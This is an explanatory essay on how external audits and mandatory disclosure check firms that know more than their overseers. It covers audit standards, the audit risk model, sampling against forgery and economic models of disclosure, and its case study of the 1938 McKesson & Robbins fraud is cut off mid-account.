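# Financial audits and mandatory disclosure as checks on firms that know more than their overseers

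## How outsiders check a firm's accounts

In an external audit, an independent accounting firm examines a company's financial statements and gives a written opinion on them. The statements are the balance sheet (what the company owns and owes on a given date), the income statement (what it earned and spent over a period), the cash flow statement, and the notes that explain the figures. Mandatory disclosure is broader and covers everything the law requires a company to publish. Investors, lenders and regulators depend on both because hardly any of them can inspect the company themselves.

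Outsiders have to judge a company by records that the company itself writes. Managers know the business, choose its transactions and keep its books, while outsiders see only reports. Suppose a bank is deciding whether to lend to a wholesaler whose balance sheet shows $40 million of inventory. The bank cannot tell from that figure whether the warehouse holds goods that will sell, goods that nobody wants, or nothing at all.

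A company can have three different advantages over the people who check it, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others:

- It has more information. The wholesaler's managers know that their largest customer is about to leave, and the bank does not. A disclosure rule or a direct question can close this gap, so long as the answer is true.
- It often has more expertise. A checker may hold every contract and still not understand what they add up to, because the company's own specialists designed the deal and have worked with it for years. More paper does not help here. The checker needs better-trained people, or rules that keep transactions simple enough to follow.
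- It controls the evidence. Managers can write false records, alter genuine ones, hold documents back, or persuade someone outside the company to vouch for a lie. Further disclosure then only adds to the false material, and the checker makes progress only with evidence that the managers could not reach.

Auditing rules openly address managers' control of the evidence. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for audits of companies listed in the United States and inspects the auditors. *AS 2401*, its standard on fraud, requires auditors to consider that managers can manipulate the records themselves, order employees to do it, or talk them into helping.

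### From the ledger to the reader

Several checks stand between a transaction and an investor's decision, and each works on the output of the one before.

Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction in at least two accounts, for equal amounts. When a wholesaler sells goods for $1,000 on credit, the bookkeeper adds $1,000 to sales and $1,000 to receivables, the money that customers owe. If the bookkeeper enters only one side, the totals stop matching, which reveals the mistake. The method gives much less protection against lies, since a liar can make two false entries as easily as one. But an invented sale of $1 million needs an invented asset to balance it, perhaps a receivable, stock or a bank deposit. That asset stays on the balance sheet until managers write it off or somebody tries to collect it, which is why auditors who suspect false profits spend so much time on assets.

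Accounting standards then require firms to report in a common format. US companies follow generally accepted accounting principles (US GAAP), and listed groups in the European Union follow International Financial Reporting Standards. The standards fix, for example, when a sale counts as revenue and which debts a company must show as its own. Without them, each manager would pick the most flattering measure, and nobody could compare two wholesalers. But because the rules are public, a company with enough expertise can design a transaction that meets the letter of a rule and defeats its purpose.

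Internal controls are a company's procedures for preventing or catching errors and theft. For example, one employee approves a payment, another makes it, and a third compares the books with the bank statement. Dividing the work this way is effective against a clerk acting alone, but not against the boss. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), a national edition of the international standard on fraud, states that auditors are more likely to miss fraud by managers than fraud by other employees, because managers can override the controls that everyone else must follow.

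The external auditor then examines the statements, and the company publishes them with the auditor's opinion. Shareholders who find problems sell, lenders who find them raise the interest rate or ask for their money back, and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) look for problems that others have missed. A false entry that starts out with convincing paperwork can pass through all these checks even when everyone doing them does their job correctly.

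### What listed companies must publish

In the United States, a listed company files an annual report with audited statements on Form 10-K and three quarterly reports on Form 10-Q. It also files a Form 8-K within days of certain important events, such as a change of auditor. An auditor reviews the quarterly figures but does not audit them. The review consists mainly of questioning managers and checking that the numbers are consistent with each other. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required quarterly and annual filing since 1970, as Rice Business' *10-Q Rarely Breaks Earnings News So Why Keep It* recounts.

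European Union law requires listed companies to publish an annual report with audited statements and a half-yearly report. It has not required quarterly statements since a 2013 reform. Companies must also disclose inside information (unpublished facts likely to move the share price) as soon as possible.

On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed to bring US practice closer to this. Its *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) would let companies file one half-yearly report, on a new Form 10-S, instead of the three 10-Qs. The half-yearly figures would have to follow US GAAP and an auditor would review them, according to Mayer Brown's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting Framework for Public Companies* (2026). The rule had not changed by late November 2026, so the 10-Q remained compulsory. On 24 November Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?*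 (2026) still described the change as a proposal, and reported that a group of Wharton professors think it overstates the benefits and understates the harms. Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, found that 99.5% of more than 170,000 original comment letters opposed the plan as of 8 August, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*, though people who write to a regulator are not a representative sample of investors.

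Optional semiannual reporting might have less practical effect than the protest suggests. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026) predicts that many companies that switch will, at least at first, still release important financial information every quarter. Readers would still lose something, because a company that reports voluntarily chooses which figures to release and can drop a measure in the quarter when it turns bad. Rice Business similarly argues that the 10-Q is rarely the first source of earnings news, but is useful because it gives readers a standardized, reviewed record for comparing companies.

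### What an auditor tests

A single line in the accounts contains several claims, which auditors call assertions, and each needs its own test.

| Assertion | The wholesaler's claim about its $40 million of inventory | A usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The goods are in the warehouse | Pick items from the ledger, then go and count them |
| Completeness | The ledger leaves nothing out | Pick items off the shelves and look for them in the ledger |
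| Valuation | The goods are worth $40 million | Compare recorded costs with recent selling prices |
| Rights | The wholesaler owns the goods | Read purchase contracts and consignment agreements |

The direction of a test affects which errors it can find. An auditor who starts from the ledger can find recorded stock that does not exist, but not a debt that the company left out, because a missing debt has no entry to pick. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, the relevance of evidence therefore depends partly on whether the auditor designed the test to find overstatement or understatement.

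A stock count can miss fraud. PCAOB guidance suggests that auditors who see a risk of inventory fraud look inside boxes, check whether goods are stacked around an empty space, and examine the purity or concentration of liquids. American auditors began routinely attending stock counts and writing to the firm's customers only after the McKesson and Robbins fraud of 1938.

Auditors look for material misstatements rather than every error. A misstatement is material if its size or nature could change a reader's decision. A common rule of thumb sets the threshold at about 5% of pre-tax profit, so an auditor might use $5 million for a company that earns $100 million before tax. Smaller misstatements can also be material. Under the international fraud standard, even a trivial fraud ordinarily counts as material if senior managers committed it, because it casts doubt on everything else they have told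 the auditor.

Much of an auditor's skill lies in judging which sources to trust. The main principle in PCAOB guidance is that evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it. In practice, auditors most trust what they count or recalculate themselves. Close behind are confirmations, which are replies sent directly to the auditor by a third party, such as a bank stating an account balance. An outside document that reaches the auditor through the company, such as a bank statement forwarded by the finance director, is weaker. The company's own records and its managers' spoken answers are weaker still. This ranking depends on who could have tampered with the evidence before it reached the auditor.

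For fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, US auditors must evaluate the reliability of outside information that the company gives them in electronic form, which requires understanding where it came from, as the PCAOB (2025) explained in a policy statement. With confirmation, auditors get the information directly from the third party, but they have to assume that the third party is independent and honest. The PCAOB acknowledges in its guidance that an auditor may receive a false confirmation from an outsider who is working with the managers.

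### The audit risk model

To decide how much testing is enough, auditors use a simple formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves statements that contain a material misstatement. Inherent risk is the chance that such a misstatement arises before any control operates. Control risk is the chance that the company's internal controls fail to stop or correct it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests then miss it. The auditor assesses inherent and control risk but can change only detection risk, by testing more or better.

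Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%, and judges inherent risk to be 0.8 and control risk 0.5. The highest tolerable detection risk is 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125, so the tests may miss a material misstatement at most 12.5% of the time. If the auditor finds the controls worthless and raises control risk to 1, the tolerable detection risk halves to 6.25%, so the auditor needs larger samples or stronger evidence.

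The formula is useful for planning, but its inputs are judgments, and one dishonest manager can make two of them wrong at once. Suppose the finance director overrides the controls, so that control risk is really 1 while the auditor's file still shows 0.5. If the tests still miss 12.5% of misstatements, true audit risk is 0.8 × 1 × 0.125, or 10%, twice the target. If the finance director also forges documents that pass every test, detection risk is 1 as well and audit risk is 80%, although the planning file still shows 5%.

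### Why sampling fails against a forger

A wholesaler may issue 200,000 invoices a year, and no auditor reads them all. Instead, the auditor picks a random sample, compares each invoice with its order, delivery note and payment, and uses the results to draw conclusions about all the invoices.

Suppose an auditor wants to be 95% sure that fewer than 3% of a company's invoices are wrong. If exactly 3% were wrong, a randomly drawn invoice would have a 97% chance of being right, and the chance that *n* invoices were all right would be 0.97<sup>*n*</sup>. The auditor needs that chance to be below 5%, which first happens at 99 invoices, where it is 4.9%. So a random sample of 99 invoices without an error is enough. The required sample is almost the same size whether the company issued 200,000 invoices or two million, which makes auditing a large company affordable.

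The calculation assumes that the auditor draws at random and recognizes a wrong item on seeing it. The second assumption is reasonable for honest mistakes, because a clerk who types $9,100 for $1,900 leaves the delivery note unchanged, but a forger alters the note to match. Let *p* be the share of false invoices and *d* the chance that the auditor recognizes a false one. The chance of a clean sample is then (1 − *pd*)<sup>*n*</sup>. In the ordinary case, with *p* at 3% and *d* at 1, 99 invoices are enough for 95% confidence. If the forgeries are good enough that the auditor catches only one in ten, a sample of 99 comes out clean 74% of the time, and the auditor would need 998 invoices for the same confidence. If the forger can produce a matching document for every item drawn, *d* is zero. The sample is then always clean, even if half the sales are false and the auditor reads all 200,000 invoices,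 because the audit tests only whether the ledger agrees with the files, and the forger wrote both.

Sampling also reduces the forger's work. An auditor usually asks for the documents behind the chosen items and waits for the company to fetch them. The forger can use that time to make the 99 delivery notes on the auditor's list instead of preparing 200,000 in advance. Surprise checks leave less time for forgery, and PCAOB guidance gives examples such as unannounced counts of stock and cash. It helps more to ask the customers whether they bought the goods, because the forger must then also control the customers, or at least the addresses to which the auditor's letters go.

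### What the opinion promises

A favorable audit opinion states that the financial statements present the company's position and results fairly, in all material respects, under the applicable accounting standards. It does not certify that the company is a good investment or that its managers are honest. The auditor gives reasonable assurance, which is less than certainty but which the PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* describes as a high level of assurance. Neither the American nor the international standards quantify it; the 5% in the worked example is a textbook convention.

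That promise covers fraud that makes the statements materially wrong. The current international text is ISA 240 (Revised), by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards auditors use in more than 130 jurisdictions. It applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so for companies that report by calendar year it first applies to the 2027 accounts. Auditors must plan for reasonable assurance that the statements contain no such fraud. They must presume a risk of fraud in revenue, test journal entries (especially those the company makes at the end of a period), make some of their procedures unpredictable, and ask whether any large unusual transaction has a business reason. The IAASB's *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025) lists several new duties, including understanding the company's whistleblower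 program and stepping back before the end of the audit to ask whether the evidence is sufficient.

The revision changed auditors' duties on forged documents less than its general tone might suggest. The IAASB removed a sentence telling auditors that they could accept records as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. But the Malaysian Institute of Accountants text still does not require auditors to perform procedures designed specifically to find forgeries. They must investigate once something looks wrong, such as a duplicated serial number, an unfamiliar logo, or an electronic file last edited after it was supposedly completed.

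American rules are much the same. AS 2401 also calls for reasonable assurance, and for auditors to keep a questioning mind whatever their past experience with the managers. It states that audits rarely involve authenticating documents, that auditors are not trained as experts in doing so, and that collusion may lead an auditor who has done everything properly to accept false evidence as persuasive. The PCAOB's *Consideration of Fraud in Financial Statement Audit* describes a project to consider whether the board should revise the standard. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, whose standards cover audits of most private US companies, has approved a new standard, SAS No. 151. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Auditing Board OKs New Standard Clarifying Auditors’ Role in Detecting Fraud* reports that it adds more specific procedures but does not change the objective of reasonable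 assurance.

Many readers of accounts expect more than this. When a company collapses and its profits turn out to have been made up, the public asks where the auditors were, assuming that an auditor's main purpose is to find fraud. Accountants call the difference between that belief and the auditor's actual duty the expectation gap. The IAASB lists public expectations and the scrutiny that followed several corporate failures among its reasons for revising ISA 240.

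Auditors have a fair case for a limited duty. They cannot search homes or compel a bank in another country to open its records, and a forensic examination of every document would cost far more than most shareholders would pay. But an opinion that depends on documents being genuine protects readers least when managers are dishonest, which is when readers need an audit most. Auditors can also use these limits as an excuse. In *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a staff statement of October 2022, Paul Munter, then the SEC's acting chief accountant, called it “deeply concerning” that auditors open discussions of fraud with what they are not responsible for, since the habit may dull their skepticism and make them less likely to detect fraud. ISA 240 now also bars auditors from using the inherent limits of an audit to justify accepting weak evidence.

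Outsiders have trouble telling when an auditor has ignored signs of forgery. A clean opinion reads the same whether the documents were genuine, the forgeries were good enough to fool the auditor, or the auditor noticed a duplicated serial number and ignored it. Someone would have to examine the auditor's working papers to tell the last two cases apart, and ordinary shareholders have no right to see them.

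## When disclosure and random checks work in theory

Shareholders cannot see an auditor's working papers, but they can draw conclusions from what a company chooses to publish and what it would lose by lying. Economists have worked out fairly exact conditions under which such inferences lead a less informed party to the truth.

### Why silence can give a firm away

Suppose firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and investors pay whatever they believe a firm is worth. Each firm knows its own quality and can publish the figure or stay silent, but it cannot publish a false one.

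If every firm stays silent, investors pay 50 for each, the average value. A firm worth 80 would lose 30, so it publishes its value, and so does every other firm worth more than 50. The silent firms are now worth between 0 and 50, so investors pay only 25 for each, and every firm worth more than 25 publishes. The price of a silent firm then drops to 12.5, then 6.25, and after six rounds it is below 1. In the end every firm publishes, except perhaps a firm worth exactly 0, which gains nothing either way.

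Economists call this process unravelling, and two papers proved versions of it in the same year. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling boxes that hold up to 100 apples. A seller who promises "at least six" apples reveals that the box holds exactly six, because with seven he would have promised at least seven and charged more. Buyers therefore assume the worst that fits the seller's statement. They can reason this out from his motives, without the rounds of my worked example or any past dealings with him.

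In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) studies a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may withhold any of them but not misreport them. He shows that the salesman reveals everything relevant to the purchase, so long as the buyer responds sensibly to each report. If the buyer could decide in advance to ignore the salesman, the salesman would have no reason to say anything useful, and this situation could persist.

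The result depends on several assumptions:

- Investors can verify claims. Grossman assumes that checking a statement costs nothing. The weight of a diamond comes close to meeting this condition, but a doctor's claim to be the best in the world does not.
- Disclosure is free.
- Everyone knows that the firm has the information. In Milgrom's model the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know."
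- The firm wants a high price. A manager who plans to buy the company wants a low one.

### What a small cost or a small doubt does

Suppose that publishing costs 5, perhaps because an accountant must certify the figure or because competitors will use it. Smith gives the general solution in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. The firm at the cut-off, *T*, must do equally well by publishing or staying silent. Publishing brings it *T* − 5 and silence brings it the average value of the silent firms, *T*/2, so *T* = 10. Every firm below 10 therefore stays silent, and investors pay 5 for a silent firm. A firm worth 12 publishes because it keeps 7, which is more than the 5 it would get by staying silent, while a firm worth 8 stays silent because it would keep only 3.

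Investors lose little here, because 5 is the right price for the silent firms on average. Firms lose more, because ninety percent of them pay 5 each to publish, yet the average price across all firms is still 50, the same as if none had published. After costs, the average firm keeps 45.5. Smith points out that firms in this model would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose, although that ignores any use outsiders could make of the information.

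Whether publishing hurts a firm in this way often depends on its competitors. News that customers want a product may attract rivals, while news of a cheaper production method that nobody can copy may deter them. Smith lists evidence that companies hide commercially useful facts by redacting contracts they must file with the SEC and withholding the profits of individual business segments.

Voluntary disclosure is less reliable when investors are unsure whether managers have information. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing future earnings. One of his two explanations is that investors cannot be sure the manager has any information. A manager with nothing to report cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one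 with no news.

In the example, let *p* be the chance that a firm knows nothing about its own quality. Uninformed firms are worth 50 on average, which raises the price of firms that stay silent. Solving Smith's equilibrium condition for qualities spread evenly from 0 to 100 gives a cut-off of 100√*p* ÷ (1 + √*p*).

| Chance that a firm is uninformed | Informed firms that stay silent |
|---|---|
| 0% | None |
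| 1% | Those below 9.1 |
| 10% | Those below 24.0 |
| 50% | Those below 41.4 |

Because of the square root, even a little doubt about whether managers have news lets many of them hide bad news. When 10% of firms have no news, about 32 in every 100 say nothing, and about 22 of those are hiding bad news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, show how some of them can be exposed. If investors learn bad news from another source and fear the worst, a manager may disclose information to show that things are not quite so bad, which reveals that the manager had been withholding it.

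These models fit some kinds of news better than others. Outsiders may well be unsure whether a drug company has its trial results yet, but Smith doubts that a firm could lack worthwhile information about its own earnings. Managers also volunteer bad news more often than the models predict, plausibly because they fear lawsuits and want a reputation for candor. The basic models leave out both motives.

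### Should the law compel disclosure?

Unravelling is a serious argument against mandatory disclosure, because if investors punish silence, a law against lying may be enough. Grossman drew that conclusion for the case where disclosure is free. He added that a broad duty to disclose could make matters worse, because sellers who fear lawsuits would publish everything they can think of and buyers would struggle to find the facts that matter.

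But he told readers to treat the policy conclusion with "extreme caution" where disclosure is costly. He also identified a case in which a disclosure law helps. A buyer who knows what to ask can treat a refusal to answer as bad news. But a house buyer may not know which of many possible defects to ask about, and it is cheaper to make the seller report known defects than to have the seller guarantee the whole house. Investors in a complicated company are often in the same position.

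The argument over securities law is older than these models. According to ProMarket, the economist George Stigler published the first serious critique of the SEC's disclosure system in 1964, and many critics followed. Two of them, the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, argued in *Mandatory Disclosure and the Protection of Investors* (1984) that companies that need capital already have reason to disclose, because investors pay less for shares they cannot assess. They accepted that companies may publish too little when much of the benefit goes to others, such as investors comparing rival firms. But they questioned whether regulators could find the right amount of disclosure, and whether anyone had shown that the benefits of the existing rules exceeded the costs.

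John Coffee, also a law professor, argued the same year in *Market Failure and the Economic Case for a Mandatory Disclosure System* that disclosure should be compulsory. An analyst who researches a company cannot keep the full value of the work, because other investors learn from the resulting trades, so analysts do too little generally useful research. They also waste effort when several of them separately find the same fact. A compulsory filing makes the company produce that fact once, for everyone. Coffee also stressed that managers' interests can differ from shareholders', such as when managers want to buy the company cheaply.

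*Law, Share Price Accuracy, and Economic Performance* reports that in 2003 the US Council of Economic Advisers still described researchers as divided over whether SEC rules improve the information investors receive.

Coffee's argument about managers seems to me the hardest to answer, since a manager who profits from a low share price has little reason to avoid the market's penalty for silence. Mandatory disclosure also restores one of the conditions for unravelling. When every listed company must produce accounts by a fixed date, none can plausibly claim to have no figures, so investors can treat silence as an admission that something is wrong. The SEC's plan to make quarterly reports optional would weaken that signal, because a company hiding a bad quarter would look like one saving money on paperwork.

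### Paying to check only the bad reports

Sometimes verification is possible but expensive. Grossman's answer for ordinary products is a warranty. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built but can see whether it breaks down. A seller who promises full compensation for breakdowns takes over that risk. Ordinary shares carry no such promise, because shareholders accept the risk of failure in return for a share of the profits. A lender has a different kind of claim, and *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), by the economist Robert Townsend, explains why that claim may take the form it does.

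In a simple version of his model, an investor funds a project whose result only the borrower sees. The borrower reports the result, and the investor can pay to learn the truth. Before the investor provides the money, the two agree which reports will trigger a check and how much the borrower will repay in each case.

All reports that trigger no check must require the same repayment. If reporting 70 meant repaying 40 and reporting 90 meant repaying 60, a borrower who earned 90 would report 70. Since checks cost money, a good contract limits them by setting one fixed repayment and having the investor check only when the borrower reports too little to cover it. In that case, the investor takes whatever money there is. This is a debt contract, and the check corresponds to bankruptcy.

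Suppose the result is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, a check costs 5, and the investor puts in 35 and must get 35 back on average. A debt contract with a fixed repayment of 50 is enough. Half the time, the investor collects 50 without checking. The other half, when the result is below 50, the investor checks and takes all of it, which is 25 on average. The investor therefore collects 37.5 on average and keeps 35 after spending an average of 2.5 on checks. An investor who took a percentage of the result instead would have to check every report. The investor would need an 80% share, worth 40 on average, and would spend 5 of it on checks, twice as much as with debt.

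However, the investor must be able to keep the promise to check. Once the borrower reports a result of 3, it makes no sense to spend 5 verifying it, and a borrower who expects the investor to skip the check can safely underreport. The model also assumes that a check reveals the truth. Townsend recognized that checking bad reports at random could cost less than checking all of them.

Townsend's model has a larger problem when applied to corporate fraud. Its borrower cheats by claiming to have too little money to repay, whereas managers who falsify accounts more often exaggerate profits, to raise the share price or obtain more credit. Debt saves on monitoring because lenders check only when a borrower reports that it cannot repay. A company that repays old lenders with money from new ones never makes that report, so it avoids the check.

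### How often an inspector must look

If bad reports are not a reliable warning, an inspector can audit firms at random. Suppose a firm gains *g* by lying. If an audit catches the lie, the firm gives up *g* and pays a penalty *F*. The inspector audits the firm with probability *a*, and an audit detects a lie with probability *d*. Because *d* describes a whole audit rather than a single invoice, it equals one minus the detection risk in the auditor's planning formula.

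A lie earns *g* when it succeeds and costs *F* when it fails, so its expected value is (1 − *ad*)*g* − *adF*. Lying does not pay when that is zero or less, which means:

*a* × *d* × (*g* + *F*) ≥ *g*

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40, *a* × *d* must be at least 10 ÷ 50, or 0.2.

| Chance that an audit detects a lie | Audit frequency needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 50% | 40% |
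| 20% | 100% |
| 10% | No frequency is enough |

An inspector responsible for 100 firms could thus deter lying with 40 audits that each have a 50% chance of catching a lie, or with 25 audits that each have an 80% chance. The second option costs less overall if each of its audits costs less than 60% more. If an audit's chance of catching a lie is below 20%, firms would still gain by lying even if the inspector audited all of them.

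Listed companies already have the audit frequency in the bottom row of that table, because the law requires an audit of their annual statements every year. Regulators who want more deterrence from the annual audit must therefore raise *d* or *F*. Higher penalties work in theory. With a detection rate of 10%, a penalty of 90 is enough. But a bankrupt company cannot pay, and a manager who expects the company to collapse without the lie may have little to lose. Large frauds also need large penalties. If the gain is 1,000 and the penalty stays at 40, audits must catch about 96% of lies.

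Repeating an audit helps only if each attempt has a new chance of catching the lie. Five independent audits, each with a detection rate *d* of 20%, would catch a lie about 67% of the time. But if the same forged document fools the auditor each year, five audits are hardly better than one. The inspector also can't easily measure *d*, because undetected frauds don't appear in the records of failed audits.

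The formula also assumes that the inspector sticks to the announced frequency. Suppose instead that the inspector decides case by case, that an audit costs 2, and that catching a liar is worth 20. If no firm lied, audits would be a waste and the inspector would stop, so lying would become profitable again. With a detection rate of 50%, the equilibrium is for 20% of firms to lie, because an audit then brings in an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × 20 = 2, which equals its cost. Raising the penalty in this version reduces the number of audits and leaves the amount of lying unchanged. A legal duty to audit every year avoids this problem because the inspector no longer chooses whether to audit.

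### What a few numbers leave out

An auditor can test only the claims a company makes, and accounting standards determine which claims those are. Some writers on management control analyze this limit using the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). The law holds that a controller needs as many distinct responses as there are disturbances to counter. If twelve things can go wrong and each needs a different remedy, a controller with four remedies will leave some problems uncorrected.

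Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, applied the law to companies in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979). No manager can follow everything that happens in a large business, so reports reduce it to what the manager can handle. The manager can't respond to anything the reports leave out. Published accounts leave out far more, because they reduce thousands of contracts and products to a few pages. Two wholesalers may both correctly report $40 million of inventory when one holds goods for hundreds of shops and the other holds one product for one chain. An auditor can confirm both totals without telling readers about this difference, unless a rule requires a note on it.

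When a buyer can take in only a few facts, someone has to choose which ones. Milgrom shows that if the seller chooses, the buyer may see only the most favorable facts and can conclude only that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. A standard format takes much of that choice away from the company, though managers can still plan around its rules. Until new lease rules took effect in 2019, a company that borrowed to buy a warehouse showed the debt on its balance sheet, while one that rented the same building on a long lease could often leave the obligation in the notes.

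## McKesson and Robbins, 1938: stock that no auditor had looked at

For more than a decade, the president of McKesson & Robbins, an American drug wholesaler, recorded a large, fictitious trade in crude drugs (raw materials such as quinine and camphor). He forged documents to support nearly every item an auditor might check. The accounting firm Price Waterhouse audited his businesses for 14 years without noticing the fraud.

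*Auditing Cases That Made A Difference* (Foster and Strauch, 2009) recounts that the company's president, who called himself Dr. F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica and already had two fraud cases behind him. In 1913 he had borrowed from several banks against human hair, then needed for women's hairstyles, that was supposedly worth $370,000. When investigators looked in the crates, they found barbershop sweepings worth $250. Price Waterhouse never physically inspected the crude drugs at McKesson and Robbins.

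In 1923 Musica founded Girard & Co., which sold high-alcohol hair tonic, much of it to bootleggers. Three years later he bought McKesson & Robbins, an old and respected company, for $1 million, and then merged regional drug distributors into it. Most of the resulting business was genuine.

Three of his brothers helped him, all under false names. George Musica was assistant treasurer and handled crude-drug purchases. Robert ran shipping, receiving and warehousing at the plant in Bridgeport, Connecticut. Arthur worked outside the company, managing the offices, mailing addresses and bank accounts of the firms it supposedly traded with. Separating purchasing from receiving did not protect McKesson, because brothers handled both.

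### A trade that existed on paper

The SEC held hearings in 1939 and reported in December 1940. Its summary, reprinted in the SEC's *Accounting Series Releases* (1968), describes the system that the brothers used from the middle of 1935. A typical transaction might have gone as follows, with a profit margin close to the one in the false figures for 1937:

1. McKesson orders $90,000 of drugs from one of five Canadian suppliers. The supplier, a shell firm, sends an invoice and reports that it is holding the goods in its own warehouse for McKesson.
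2. Manning & Company, supposedly a Montreal bank, reports that it has paid the supplier from McKesson's balance.
3. W. W. Smith & Company, supposedly a sales agent, reports that it has sold the drugs to a foreign customer for $100,000 and that the goods have left the supplier's warehouse. McKesson's clerks type an invoice. George Musica takes it to mail and probably destroys it.
4. Manning reports that the customer has paid. McKesson's balance is now $10,000 higher, and the money goes toward the next purchase.

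The customers were real foreign companies that had done no such business with McKesson. Arthur Musica typed the shell firms' letters in Brooklyn on printed letterheads, using a different typewriter for each firm. He sent most of the letters to an office in Montreal, where a typist put them in new envelopes and mailed them to McKesson. The same clerks entered these papers and the company's genuine sales in the books.

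Each round added a profit to the books but brought in no money. The brothers may have kept putting the profits into more imaginary stock because a large balance in Montreal would have made directors ask why the company didn't bring it home. At the end of 1937 McKesson reported total assets of more than $87 million, of which about $19 million did not exist. The false items were $10 million of stock, $9 million of receivables and only $75,000 of cash. False sales that year came to $18.2 million, with a false gross profit of $1.8 million. When the fraud came out in December 1938, the fictitious assets had reached about $21 million.

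Before 1931 McKesson paid cash for its imaginary purchases, and the brothers sent most of it back as payments from imaginary customers. This must have made the sales more convincing, since an auditor could trace the receipts to actual deposits. According to the SEC, $24.8 million left the company in connection with the false trade, and all but $2.9 million came back. McKesson also paid W. W. Smith commissions and $18,000 a year, and Manning $12,000 a year, for services that neither performed.

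Clikeman, in *McKesson & Robbins*, concludes that the Canadian subsidiary existed mainly so that the brothers could skim profits. In his suicide note, Musica claimed that he had invented profits to keep the company out of its bondholders' hands and had paid blackmailers out of the proceeds. He had obvious reasons to present himself favorably, but the amounts partly support his account. About $21 million of assets were missing but only $2.9 million of cash was gone, so most of the shortfall was profit that the company had never earned.

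### Why the audit found nothing

Price Waterhouse checked many of the company's documents. In March 1939 the American Institute of Accountants (1939), the profession's national body, summarized the auditors' testimony in a confidential letter to its members.

| What the auditors wanted to establish | What they looked at | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| The suppliers held the stock | Letters from the five suppliers, mailed directly to the auditors | Forged by Arthur Musica |
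| The stock carried the right price | Purchase invoices and prices in trade journals | Invoices forged, journals genuine |
| Customers owed the money | Sales invoices, stock records and shipping notices | All false or forged |
| Customers later paid | Notices and statements from Manning | Forged |
| The sales agent was sound | A guarantee from its parent company and a report from the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet | Worthless or forged |

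The trade journals were the only independent source in the table, and an auditor could use them to check the price of quinine but not whether McKesson owned any. Agreement between an invoice, a shipping notice and a bank statement is good evidence when a supplier, a shipper and a bank have each written their own, because a false document will usually contradict the others. The Musicas had produced all three, so the agreement showed only that they had kept their forgeries consistent.

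The auditors' choice of tests was normal for the time. In its guide, *Examination of Financial Statements by Independent Public Accountants* (1936), the American Institute of Accountants told auditors to rely mainly on the company's officers and employees for the quantity and condition of stock, although it also called for reasonable inquiries and tests. According to Baxter's *McKesson & Robbins* (1999), Price Waterhouse agreed in 1924, when it took on the audit, not to inspect stock or write to customers. The auditors later suggested to Musica that they write to customers, but he asked them not to.

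The auditors thought the letters unnecessary anyway, because the foreign accounts looked excellent. At the end of 1937 the crude-drug ledgers held more than 700 customer balances. They showed large collections soon afterward and no bad debts or allowances to customers. W. W. Smith had also guaranteed losses of up to $900,000. Real customers dispute bills and sometimes go bankrupt, so a record this clean could have been a reason to check further. Time's *Price, Water-house Pays* reported that when the story broke, a Price Waterhouse man called crude drugs "the best-run department in the business".

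Price Waterhouse also spent little of its audit on the units involved in the fraud. It worked 21,000 hours on the 1937 accounts, but about 97% of that time went to unconnected parts of the company, mostly wholesale houses. That left roughly 630 hours for the two units that recorded the false trade and accounted for about 30% of the reported assets. The auditors did make limited inspections of stock at the wholesale houses, where it was real.

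The SEC concluded that the audits substantially met the mandatory standards of the day. It still blamed Price Waterhouse for a lack of vigilance, and said that resourceful auditors who followed up the many odd circumstances available to them should have found the fraud. Foster and Strauch give examples from the records, in which McKesson supposedly ordered more musk than the world's Himalayan musk deer could supply and moved goods from South America to Australia by truck. Such details are easier to spot once you know the business was false, and the SEC accepted that the auditors might have missed or explained away many of them, but the auditors had 14 years in which to become suspicious.

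Price Waterhouse answered that no practical audit could defeat a conspiracy led by the president himself, and that such cases were too rare to justify the cost of trying. Others concluded that only checking every transaction would have caught him. The SEC disagreed, because the same staff would have read more forged papers of the same kind. It thought sampling was sound, but that auditors should inspect assets or write to outsiders more often. Price Waterhouse had a point about cost, but a visit to one Canadian warehouse would have added little to 21,000 hours of work.

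### The treasurer's questions

Julian Thompson, a former banker who had admired Musica and become McKesson's treasurer, exposed the fraud. In 1937 he began to wonder why the crude-drug business, apparently the company's most profitable, never sent any cash back to the company. The board told Musica to cut the company's stocks by $4 million, including $1 million of crude drugs. Musica had no drugs to sell, so he couldn't comply, and a year later the recorded stock was larger. When Thompson offered to visit the Canadian warehouses during a summer vacation, Musica kept calling him back to the office for meetings.

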